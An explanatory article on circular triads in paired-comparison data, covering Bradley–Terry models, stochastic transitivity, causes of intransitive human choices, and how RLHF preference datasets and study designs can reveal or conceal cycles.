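# Circular triads in paired comparisons: measuring intransitive preferences and training AI systems on them

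## Paired comparisons, circular triads and the assumption behind reward models

Paired comparison measures preference by having a judge choose between two items at a time. Psychologists have used it since the 1890s, food companies run taste tests with it, and AI developers now train chatbots on the results. The choices sometimes form a circle. The smallest is a circular triad, in which the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

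Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper and then compares three answers. Answer A is two lines long, B is a paragraph that adds a little, and C fills a page and covers everything. The person makes three choices, each sensible enough on its own. They pick A over B because B is longer and hardly more useful, and they pick B over C for the same reason. But they pick C over A, because the gap in usefulness between those two is too wide to ignore.

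Suppose the answers have scores rA, rB and rC, and the person always picks the answer with the higher score. Picking A over B requires rA > rB, and picking B over C requires rB > rC, so rA > rC. But the person picked C over A, which requires rC > rA, a contradiction. Scores can match at most two of the three choices, and collecting more data about the same person won't help if the person keeps choosing the same way. This is a problem for AI developers because the standard way to train a chatbot on human preferences begins by turning comparisons into scores of this kind.

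### Tournaments and why triads are enough

The British statistician Maurice Kendall pointed out that a set of paired comparisons is more general than a ranking. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, but a judge who compares each pair separately can still prefer C to A. Kendall thought this might happen because a preference can involve several factors at once, and he saw the chance to detect such effects as a reason to use paired comparisons. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives the more practical reason that people find it easier to compare two things than to rank a long list. Someone who collects pairs only for convenience will tend to treat circular preferences as noise, whereas on Kendall's view they may be part of what the comparisons are meant to reveal.

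Among n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six items give 15 pairs and ten give 45. If the judge compares every pair once and never declares a tie, the result is called a tournament, after round-robin tournaments in sport. It can be drawn as a dot for each item and, for each pair, an arrow from the preferred item to the other. A tournament is transitive if, whenever the judge picks A over B and B over C, the judge also picks A over C. The items can then be ranked in an order that agrees with every arrow.

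Cycles can be longer than three items. A judge might pick A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. Nobody needs to search for these separately, because every longer cycle in a tournament contains a circular triad. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) state this without proof in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, but the proof is short. In a cycle of four or more items, x1 beats x2, x2 beats x3, and so on until the last item beats x1. If the judge picked x3 over x1, then x1, x2 and x3 form a circular triad. If the judge picked x1 over x3, removing x2 leaves a cycle with one item fewer. Repeating this step either finds a triad along the way or shrinks the cycle to three items, which form a triad.

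*Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a manual page for a statistics package on R Documentation, reproduces a 1940 table of one dog's choices among six foods. The dog picked meat over chocolate, chocolate over pear, pear over cheese, cheese over apple, and apple over meat, which is a cycle of five foods. It also picked meat over pear, so the cycle still holds without chocolate. It picked meat over cheese, so pear can be removed too. This leaves a circular triad of meat over cheese, cheese over apple, and apple over meat.

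A tournament is transitive exactly when it contains no circular triads, so testing ten items for transitivity means checking 120 triples. This is guaranteed only if the tournament is complete, meaning that the judge has compared every pair. If a judge compares four items in a ring but never compares opposite items, the preferences can form a cycle of four with no circular triad.

The dog example comes from Kendall and Babington Smith's *On the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1940), published in *Biometrika*, which introduced the number of circular triads as a measure of how consistent a set of choices is. Their coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as the number of items allows. They also found the formula for that maximum, as Beineke and Harary acknowledge in *The Maximum Number of Strongly Connected Subtournaments*. The experimental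 method was much older. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, dates it to work that Witmer and Cohn published in 1894. The 1940 paper added a way to test whether a judge's choices are consistent enough for a ranking to be meaningful. Iida describes it as a consistency test that researchers still use in sensory testing, where people judge things like taste and smell.

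### How comparisons become a score

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) outlines the standard method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model trained on good example answers. They show people pairs of responses to a prompt and record which one each person picks. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that assigns a single number to a prompt and response. Then they train the language model to produce responses that get higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

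To fit the reward model they need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the judge picks A, and rA and rB are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

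Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the formula to Zermelo, who proposed it for chess in 1929, and notes that various people have rediscovered it since. Bradley gives each item a positive "worth" and makes the probability of choosing A over B equal to A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. This is the same model, with the score equal to the logarithm of the worth. In one of his examples, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, and the fitted worths were about 0.52, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.11. The model predicts that tasters will choose the best version over the worst with probability 0.52/(0.52 + 0.11), or about 0.83. They did so 112 times out of 140, which is 0.80.

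Ten items have 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, and the Bradley–Terry model replaces those 45 numbers with nine score differences. This simplification is even more important for a reward model than for a taste test, since a reward model has to score responses that no one has compared. But it relies on an assumption about how the probabilities are related. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over C, defined as P(A over C)/P(C over A), must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, because the score differences add up and the odds are their exponentials. If the judge picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds are 7/3 and 4. Their product is 28/3, so under the model, the judge must pick A over C about 90% of the time.

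### Transitivity when the judge wavers

Real judges don't always choose alike, so ordinary transitivity is too blunt a condition to place on them. Stochastic transitivity restates it in terms of probabilities. Suppose that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5. There are then three conditions of increasing strictness that one can place on P(A over C):

| Condition | Requirement for P(A over C) | Example with P(A over B) = 0.70 and P(B over C) = 0.80 |
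|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Moderate | at least the smaller of the other two | 0.75 |
| Strong | at least the larger of the other two | 0.85 |

If P(A over C) is 0.60, it meets the weak condition but fails the moderate one because it is below 0.70. At 0.75, it meets the moderate condition but not the strong one. At 0.40, it would fail even the weak condition, and the probabilities themselves would form a circle, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A.

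Bradley–Terry always satisfies the strong condition. If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5, then rA − rB and rB − rC are both zero or more. Their sum is rA − rC, which is therefore at least as large as either. The probability rises with the difference, so P(A over C) is at least as large as P(A over B) and P(B over C). The converse doesn't hold. The judge in the last row of the table satisfies strong stochastic transitivity with P(A over C) at 0.85, but Bradley–Terry would require 0.90.

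Raheja and Pochhi state the assumption differently, saying that if the judge prefers the first response to the second and the second to the third, then the judge prefers the first to the third "with high probability". This overstates what the model implies, since two preferences of 0.55 give only about 0.60 under the formula. The model does rule out a reversal, where A is ahead of B and B ahead of C but C is ahead of A.

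Bradley reported that in his fairly extensive experience of food and consumer testing, the Bradley–Terry model usually fitted well. In the taste test above, a formal check found no reason to doubt it. When the model did fail, he often found that one or more of the items had some characteristic that the others lacked, which might sway the judges whenever those items came up. This is decent evidence that the assumption isn't foolish, but it probably carries over to chatbots only in part. Four versions of one product differ in a few ways, whereas two answers to a question can differ in length, accuracy, tone, layout and what they leave out, and a judge may attend to different features in different pairs. Raheja and Pochhi say flatly that human preferences do contain cycles. Just dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the assumption. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains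 the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Single choices, one person's probabilities, and majorities

A circular triad in a table of choices reflects only three single choices, so it may mean very little. Suppose the judge with probabilities 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, who fits the Bradley–Terry model, goes through the three pairs once, making each choice independently. The chance of picking A over B, B over C and C over A is about 5.4%. A circle in the opposite direction is equally likely, as it always is under Bradley–Terry, because the odds around the triple multiply to one. So roughly one round in nine contains a circular triad, even though a set of scores underlies the choices. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair produces a circle in 25% of rounds.

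Suppose instead that one person's choice probabilities form a cycle, with the judge picking A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.80 each. No scores can fit these probabilities, however much data there is. But a single round of the three comparisons has only a 52% chance of producing a circular triad, so nearly half the time the choices look like an ordinary ranking. One pass through the pairs therefore can't show whether a judge's probabilities form a cycle.

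Even a cycle in the probabilities doesn't show that the person held a circular preference at any one moment. Someone might rank the answers A, B, C when in a hurry, B, C, A when relaxed, and C, A, B when worried about the jumper. Each ranking is transitive, but if the three moods are equally common, the person picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

If three people take the place of the three moods, the result is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century thinker who noticed that majority votes can form a cycle. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent.

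Real majorities can come close to a Condorcet cycle. Cattelan discusses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities in pairs. The majorities produce a consistent order, with London first, then Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan and Stockholm. But St. Gallen beat Barcelona by only 144 to 134 and Milan by only 140 to 135, while Barcelona beat Milan by 132 to 104. If three of the students who picked St. Gallen over Milan had picked Milan instead, the majorities would have formed a cycle among those three universities. We can't tell from the totals whether any individual student chose in a circle.

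These differences are easy to miss because people use the same formula for all of them. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, whose *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, took it to apply fundamentally to a single observer. Modern uses are looser. The LessWrong post *fullrank bayesian noisy sorting* offers Bradley–Terry as a common model for uncertain comparisons, including cases where three-quarters of human raters prefer one language model's response to another and cases where one person prefers one food to another on 80% of days. That may be fine for producing a ranking, but not for finding out why a ranking fails. A pooled dataset in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, could come from people whose preferences shift with their moods or from groups of people whose differing preferences never change. Telling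 these apart requires knowing who made each choice and having at least some of the judges compare the same pair more than once.

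## How circular triads arise in human judgements

Whether a circular triad recurs when the judge repeats the comparisons depends on its cause. Some triads come from mistakes in comparing items of nearly equal merit, and these average out over many comparisons. But a careful judge can also make the same circular choices every time, and a group can make circular choices even though none of its members would.

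### Close items and error

Even a judge who fits the Bradley–Terry model produces some circular triads, and many more when the items are closely matched. If the odds between neighbouring items are 3 to 1, the judge picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.75 each, and A over C with probability 0.90. The chance of a circular triad, counting both directions, is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, or about 11%. This chance falls to 2% when the odds are 9 to 1, and rises to 18% when they are 2 to 1 and 25% when all three items are equal.

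*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives 25% as the highest rate of circular triads that random error around a transitive order can produce. This is right if the probabilities meet the moderate condition, which requires P(A over C) to be at least q, the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C). The chance of a circle is then at most q(1 − q), which peaks at 25% when q is 0.5. If the probabilities meet only the weak condition, the chance can exceed 25%. For example, a judge who is certain about A over B and about B over C, but undecided between A and C, would produce a circle half the time. Such error would be odd, because the items furthest apart in the order would be the hardest to tell apart.

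The evidence is mixed on whether circular triads depend mainly on which items the judge compares, as they should if errors between close items were the only cause. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* (Hendel, 1977) tested this with 276 high school students and 358 college students, using questionnaires about vocational needs, mate preferences and foods. Each had 190 pairs, the number needed for a complete comparison of 20 items. The results suggested that circular triads depended more on differences between the students than on the items, although levels also differed between the three questionnaires. *Dimensions of Response Consistency in Paired Comparisons* (Sadacca, 1962) had already studied inconsistency as something that varies between people, counting circular triads over twelve sets of comparisons. I think closeness could still explain the triads, because two foods may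 be nearly equal for one student and far apart for another. But a high count could come from a careless judge as easily as from a difficult set of items.

There is also evidence that circular triads can be fairly harmless. In *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, Peterson and Brown (1998) had people choose among goods and sums of money. Some choices were inconsistent, but the data supported transitivity and each person's overall order of preference was highly reliable, as we'd expect if most of the inconsistencies were slips.

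### Different attributes decide different pairs

A judge who makes no slips can still choose in a circle if the items differ in several ways. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should expect circular preferences when people rely on numerous criteria. His best-known evidence is an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give the descriptions:

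| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Candidate A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. A student who picks whichever candidate is ahead on more attributes will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Seventeen students made circular choices, and all 17 circles ran in this direction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a circle is equally likely to run in either direction, so the chance of all 17 running the predicted way is 1 in 131,072. This makes slips alone a very poor explanation for the circles.

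Still, the other 45 students produced a ranking, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence. The choices were hypothetical and the experiment was fairly informal. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counts it among several studies that found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Both findings can hold, because 17 people choosing in a circle needn't make the choice probabilities of all 62 circular. In a more recent experiment, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners and compared four transitive models with four that allow circles. In *Transitive Mate Preferences* they report that, overall, every transitive model accounted for the choices better than the intransitive ones.

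Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that choosing the option that is better on more attributes can lead to circular preferences even when each winner is better on eleven attributes out of twelve. For example, the order of twelve options on the first attribute, from best to worst, could be 1 to 12. On the second attribute it could be 2 to 12 and then 1, on the third 3 to 12 and then 1 and 2, and so on for all twelve attributes. Each option from 1 to 11 then beats the next one on eleven attributes, but option 12 also beats option 1 on eleven.

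Judges can also produce circles by putting one attribute first and ignoring small differences on it. Here are some numbers for the answers about the wine-stained jumper:

| Answer | Accuracy (out of 100) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 words |
| B | 78 | 120 words |
| C | 86 | 400 words |

Suppose the judge cares most about accuracy but treats any gap of 10 points or less as a tie, and breaks ties by picking the shorter answer. A and B are 8 points apart, so the judge picks A, which is shorter. B and C are also 8 points apart, so the judge picks B for the same reason. A and C are 16 points apart, so the judge picks C, which is more accurate. Decision theorists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It's reasonable when the main attribute is hard to measure. In Tversky's example, an employer prefers the more intelligent applicant but knows that IQ tests are unreliable, so he ignores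 differences of a few points and goes by experience instead. Tversky also found people who seemed to follow such a rule, and their choices formed the predicted circles, though researchers still dispute whether individuals' preferences are truly intransitive.

Whether a judge chooses in a circle depends on how large a gap in accuracy the judge ignores. A judge who ignores only gaps smaller than 8 points will always pick the more accurate answer, which gives the ranking C, B, A. One who ignores gaps of up to 16 points will always pick the shorter answer, which gives A, B, C. Only judges in between choose in a circle, because they ignore the two 8-point gaps but not the 16-point gap. A judge who traded accuracy against length at a fixed rate would never choose in a circle. For example, if one point of accuracy were worth 20 words, A, B and C would score 68, 72 and 66, and the judge would always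 rank them B, A, C.

Missing information can have a similar effect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people gave more weight to an attribute when they could see it for both options. Suppose three students are competing for a scholarship. X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. If a judge compares each pair on the one subject they share, X beats Y on English, Y beats Z on history, and Z beats X on maths. Answers to a chatbot prompt also often overlap only partly, so a judge might compare them on the points they both mention.

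### Choosing whatever wins more often

Circles can even arise when every outcome has a definite value and the judge always recognises the higher one. Consider three dice:

- A has the faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1
- B has a 3 on every face
- C has the faces 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2

A beats B whenever A rolls a 4, which has probability 2/3. B beats C whenever C rolls a 2, also with probability 2/3. C beats A if C rolls a 5 (probability 1/3), or if C rolls a 2 and A rolls a 1 (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), for a total of 5/9. So each die loses to one of the others more often than not, even though all three average 3. The circle arises because a win counts the same whether the margin is one point or four.

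This is the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, named after the mathematicians who described it in 1959. They also proved that with three independent quantities, the smallest of the three winning probabilities can't exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that whether it is sensible to prefer the option that wins more often depends on what the judge gets out of the choice. Someone betting on a race between two runners cares only about who wins, so they should back A against B, B against C and C against A if those are the likely winners. Someone choosing a pie cares about how good it tastes, and probably much less about whether the rejected pie would have been slightly worse. A person who wants a useful answer from a chatbot is more like the pie eater, but a developer who ranks chatbots by how often their answers win is counting wins, as the bettor does. If the quality of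 three chatbots' answers varied like the rolls of these dice, their win rates would form a circle even though every answer had a score.

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox as a recipe for lotteries that might produce circles in human choices. They gave 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries, one of them a control. The students compared every pair twice, with other tasks in between, and each student received the winnings from one question drawn at random. The set that produced the most circles was:

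- X: £15, £15 or £3, each with probability 1/3
- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: £27, £5 or £5, each with probability 1/3

As with the dice, X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five-ninths of the time. The students' choices were circular in 119 of 200 cases (59.5%). The average rate was 26.5% across the ten sets other than the control, and 6% in the control.

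The 59% is far above what ordinary error can produce. The choices were also more stable than they would be if error explained them. Across the ten sets, students made the same three choices both times in 366 cases out of 1,000, and 117 of those repeated patterns (32%) were circular. If the circles had mostly been errors, they should have been rarer among the repeated patterns than among all the choices, but they were slightly more common. The 51 students who changed their minds least also chose in a circle more often than the other 49, with an average of 6.2 times out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6.

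However, most of the circles ran in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. Students tended to pick the lottery that usually pays less in each pair: Y over X (71.5% of the time), Z over Y (64.5%) and X over Z (73%). Across the ten sets, circles in this reverse direction outnumbered the predicted ones by 19 to 7. So the paradox was useful for designing the lotteries, but it explained poorly why people's choices were circular. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people focus on the size of the prizes when one option is certain, and on the chances when both are risky. If so, these circles are another case of different attributes deciding different pairs.

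The effect also depended on the exact prizes. In another set, Butler and Pogrebna kept X and Z similar but swapped which had the lower minimum prize, so that X paid £15, £15 or £5 and Z paid £30, £3 or £3. The number of circles fell from 119 to 42. I wouldn't read the 26.5% average as an estimate of how often people choose in circles generally, since they built the lotteries to provoke circular choices.

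### Pooling judges, and one judge who shifts

When equal numbers of judges hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the result is a Condorcet cycle with majorities of 2 to 1. Groups of unequal size can also produce a cycle. If 45% of judges hold the first ranking, 30% the second and 25% the third, A beats B with 70%, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 55%. These three rankings produce a cycle as long as each group contains fewer than half the judges.

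The three majorities in a cycle can't all exceed two-thirds, because each judge's ranking can agree with at most two of the three links. If three judges each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. As the number of judges grows, the figure approaches 8.8%, well below the 25% expected when a coin toss decides each comparison.

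The same arithmetic applies to one person whose criterion shifts. If the person keeps to one criterion for a whole session, that session contains no circular triads, and the cycle appears only when someone pools the sessions. If the person instead picks one of the three rankings at random before each comparison, each choice follows the circle with probability 2/3. All three choices follow it with probability 8/27, and all three go the other way with probability 1/27, so a circular triad appears in a third of rounds. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce one in only a quarter of rounds, even though this person follows a consistent ranking in every comparison.

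Butler and Pogrebna tested this explanation by also asking the students to rank all three lotteries at once. Anyone who puts Y first must be using a ranking that has Y above Z. So if students were drawing rankings in this way, Y couldn't come first more often than it beats Z in a direct comparison. In the set with the most circles, students put Y first 48.5% of the time but picked it over Z only 35.5% of the time. Shifting between fixed rankings can't explain that gap, unless seeing all three lotteries together changed how often students used each ranking. That would also be a problem for fixed scores, because choices would then depend on which options are shown.

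### The comparison procedure

Researchers can cause circles by the way they collect choices, commonly by forcing judges to pick when they have no preference. In Cattelan's university data, 67 of the 303 students expressed no preference between Milan and Barcelona. Butler and Pogrebna, by contrast, made students move a slider away from "No preference" before they could continue. Suppose a judge can't tell A from B or B from C, but can tell A from C and always picks A. Forced to choose, the judge tosses a coin for the first two pairs. The result is a circle whenever B beats A and C beats B, which happens 25% of the time. A judge who tosses a coin for all three pairs produces circles just as often.

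The order of presentation can create circular triads or hide them. Suppose that a judge finds three items equal but picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. If the researcher always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, a circular triad appears in 37% of rounds. If the researcher shows each pair in alphabetical order, the rate is 21%. A judge who always picks the first item produces a circular triad every time with the rotating order and a consistent ranking every time with the alphabetical one. Choosing the order at random for each pair makes the rate 25%, as expected for a judge with no preference among the items and no bias toward either position.

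Tired judges make more errors, which can produce more circular triads. Suppose the judge from the first example, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90, answers half the questions by tossing a coin after an hour. The probabilities drop to 0.625, 0.625 and 0.70, and the rate of circular triads roughly doubles, from 11% to 22%. An auditor can check for fatigue by comparing early and late choices. Butler and Pogrebna's students made circular choices 27.1% of the time in the first block and 25.8% in the second, so fatigue probably didn't cause their results. However, they had five days to finish the questions online, and fatigue may affect someone judging 190 pairs in one sitting more.

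| Source | Pattern in repeated data | Would more data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error between close items | Circles come and go, and under Bradley–Terry run equally often in both directions | Yes, averaging repeated choices recovers the order |
| Several attributes | The same judge repeats the same circle in the same direction | No |
| Choosing what wins more often | Single outcomes vary, but the win rates settle into a circle | No |
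| Pooling judges with different rankings | Each judge is consistent, but the majorities form the same circle again and again | No, but separating the judges reveals the rankings |
| One judge whose criterion shifts | Circles come and go, mostly in one direction | No, unless the researcher knows which criterion applied to each choice |
| Forced choice without a preference | Choices between indistinguishable items change from round to round | Yes, they average out at 50% |
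| Fixed order of presentation | The same circle returns while the order stays the same | Only if the researcher varies the order |
| Fatigue | Circles become more common late in a session | Yes, if the judge's underlying order is transitive |

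## Collecting comparisons so that circular triads can be seen

A circular triad can appear in a dataset only if someone has compared all three pairs of its items. Several of the largest public datasets of preferences over chatbot responses contain no sets of three responses compared this way. Others contain many, but in a form that makes circular triads impossible.

### One pair per prompt

LMArena is a website where people type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. One release of its data holds 135,634 votes from 2025. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) explains that each prompt comes with the result for just one pair of models. Because nobody compared either response with a third, the release contains no testable triad of responses, and more votes collected this way wouldn't add one. Compar:IA,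 a similar site that the French government runs, also shows two responses per prompt, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026).

Datasets from paid annotators often have the same gap. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on 40,476 samples, each with two responses. The first dataset in that series had four responses per prompt, but *HelpSteer2* (2024) cut the number to two to make the annotators' task less demanding. That may well have improved the ratings, but a circular triad needs at least three responses to the same prompt.

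Arena votes can still reveal circles in the models' win rates. But different people judged different prompts for each pair in a circle, so such a circle wouldn't show that any one person's choices were circular. The release also has only about 98 votes per pair on average, because its 53 models make 1,378 pairs.

### Rankings, ratings and single picks

The best-known comparisons derived from rankings are those used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs and 84 complete triples, but no triple can be circular because a single ranking puts all the responses in one order. The absence of circular triads in this data is therefore not evidence that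 the annotators' preferences were transitive.

The developers used rankings to collect comparisons faster, but the extra pairs add little new information because, in a ranking of nine, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. The reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled pairs from different prompts together, so they trained it on all the pairs from each prompt at once.

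Ratings, like rankings, always produce transitive pairs when they come from a single scale. In UltraFeedback, each prompt has four responses, which are scored on four dimensions such as helpfulness and honesty. Pairs derived from the scores on any one dimension are transitive, so *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) had to construct circular preferences for training by switching to a different dimension for each pair.

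SHP-2 takes its preferences from the scores of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. As Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) explain in *LFQA-HP-1M*, it treats comment A as preferred to B if A was posted later and still has a higher score. If A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B than C, then A is also later and higher-scoring than C, so these preferences can't form a circle. Their dataset has 1.3 million preferences, nearly all of which must come from SHP-2, because the other two sources have only about 53,000 judgements in total.

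Asking annotators to pick one favourite from a larger set doesn't reveal circular triads either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators chose the best of four responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 of these choices into 9,432 pairs by pairing each winner with each of the three losers. The losers are never compared with each other, so no triple is complete. Pooling annotators wouldn't fix this. If ten people see the same four responses, A beats B in the pooled pairs exactly when more people picked A than B, and comparing counts this way can't produce a circular triad.

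### What complete comparison costs

Every triple can be tested only if the judge compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n items, or 435 for 30 items. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had language models compare households two at a time to decide who should get housing help first. One of their datasets has 698 families, which would need 243,253 comparisons. To reduce the number of comparisons, the researchers gave each pair a 40% chance of being included.

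Skipping pairs loses triples much faster than it saves comparisons. If each pair has an independent probability p of inclusion, all three pairs of a triple make it in with probability p³. Thirty items have 4,060 triples, and at p = 0.4 only 6.4% of them, or about 260, are testable:

| Probability of including each pair | Expected comparisons | Expected testable triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 435 | 4,060 |
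| 0.7 | 305 | 1,393 |
| 0.4 | 174 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 87 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 4 |

Losing most of the triples hardly matters with 698 families, since 6.4% of their 56 million triples is still about 3.6 million, plenty for estimating ζ. With six responses to a prompt, though, p = 0.4 leaves about one testable triple out of 20. An auditor with a small budget usually does better by comparing every pair among fewer items. For example, 171 comparisons cover every pair among 19 of 30 items, which gives 969 testable triples instead of 260 but leaves the other 11 items unexamined.

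The decision to skip a pair also mustn't depend on the judge's earlier answers. Sorting software saves work by skipping any comparison whose result follows from the others, so it never finds a circle. When B beats both A and C, the third comparison can't complete a circle, and Jahan and colleagues class such a triple as not testable. Skipping that comparison is fine as long as the triple still counts as transitive. If an auditor drops every triple in which B won or lost both of its comparisons, a judge who tosses coins will seem to produce circles in 50% of triples instead of 25%.

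Even one accidentally skipped comparison can leave several triples untestable. Cattelan reports that 91 of the 303 students in the Vienna survey overlooked the comparison between Paris and Milan. That pair belongs to four of the 20 triples, so at most 16 can be tested for each of those students.

### Ties and position

Ties remove pairs from a tournament, just as skipping does. In the samples that *DIAL* (2026) uses from Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and MT-Bench, a set of benchmark questions with human judgements, about 30% of the human votes are ties or "both bad". If ties fell at random, only 0.7³, or about 34%, of otherwise complete triples would have a winner in every pair. Forcing judges to choose avoids ties, but it adds meaningless circular triads from judges who have no preference.

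A good compromise is to force a choice and ask how strong the preference is. Wang and colleagues' annotators had to say whether one response was slightly better, better or much better, with a separate option for when neither response was valid. An auditor can then count circular triads in all the choices, and again after dropping triples that contain a slight preference. If most of the circular triads disappear, near-ties probably caused them. This check requires either a tie option or a strength rating.

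Pokharel and colleagues randomised the order of presentation for each comparison. This stops position bias from producing or hiding the same circles every time, but the bias still adds noise. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that language models with a strong position bias are more likely to show intransitive preferences. Recording which response came first therefore helps, as does showing each pair again in reverse order, which *DIAL* did with its language-model judges. If an auditor doesn't control position, the presence or absence of a circle shows little about what the judge prefers.

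Averages across a dataset are a weak substitute. Wang and colleagues infer low position bias from a mean preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. That is reassuring about the dataset as a whole, but the biases of one annotator who favours the first response and another who favours the second would cancel out in the mean.

### Repeats, and who made each choice

If judges see each pair only once, an auditor can count circular triads but can't tell which would recur if the judges compared the pairs again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. Repeats matter because a person's ratings can change. In PRISM, which has some repeats, one annotator rated the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

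Comparisons can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. We'd expect the same rate from a judge who picks their favourite response in each pair 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even if that judge's favourites followed a consistent ranking, 16% of triples would be circular in a single pass. But the sample is tiny, and some pairs are surely more stable than others.

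If judges repeat a comparison too soon, they may remember their first choice and stick to it, which can make a slip look like a stable preference. After a gap of months, a real change of mind can look like error. Three days to a week seems a sensible compromise, though the judge may still remember. A language model has no such memory if each comparison starts a fresh conversation. But when its settings make its output nearly deterministic, repeating the same question reveals little, and it is more useful to reverse the order of the options or reword the question.

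Repeats only help if the auditor knows who made each choice. LMArena's voters are anonymous, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) had to group them by prompt language. Without identities, an auditor can't tell a Condorcet cycle from cycles within individual people's choices. For a language-model judge, the auditor should record the model version, settings and prompt wording. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model's pooled choices can also form a cycle when they mix several transitive orderings.

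Judges' names don't help, however, if each judge sees only scattered pairs. Cattelan notes that the results are independent when a different person judges every pair, which simplifies the statistics, but then no one has compared all three pairs in a triple. The MT-Bench data are nearly complete overall, but not for each judge. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses 2,396 of these comparisons, covering six models across 160 contexts, which is four short of a complete design. Because each result is a majority vote, a circle in that table is among majorities and may not exist in any one judge's preferences.

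Auditors also need the judges' original choices, before any cleaning. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded samples where even those three differed widely. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to help filter tens of millions of pairs. A reward model's predictions can't form a circle, so keeping the labels it agrees with tends to remove circles from the data.

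### A design for one annotator

Suppose a developer wants to know whether one annotator has circular preferences. The developer picks eight prompts with six responses each, because six responses to a single prompt are too few for a convincing test against random choice. Each prompt has 15 pairs and 20 triples, so there are 120 pairs and 160 triples in all. The annotator compares all 120 pairs and repeats them a week later with the positions reversed, making 240 comparisons. At two minutes each, that is eight hours of work, which the developer can split into four sittings.

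The developer shuffles the pairs so that the same prompt never comes up twice in a row. This makes it harder for the annotator to remember two choices and adjust the third to fit. The annotator must choose one response each time and say how strong the preference is.

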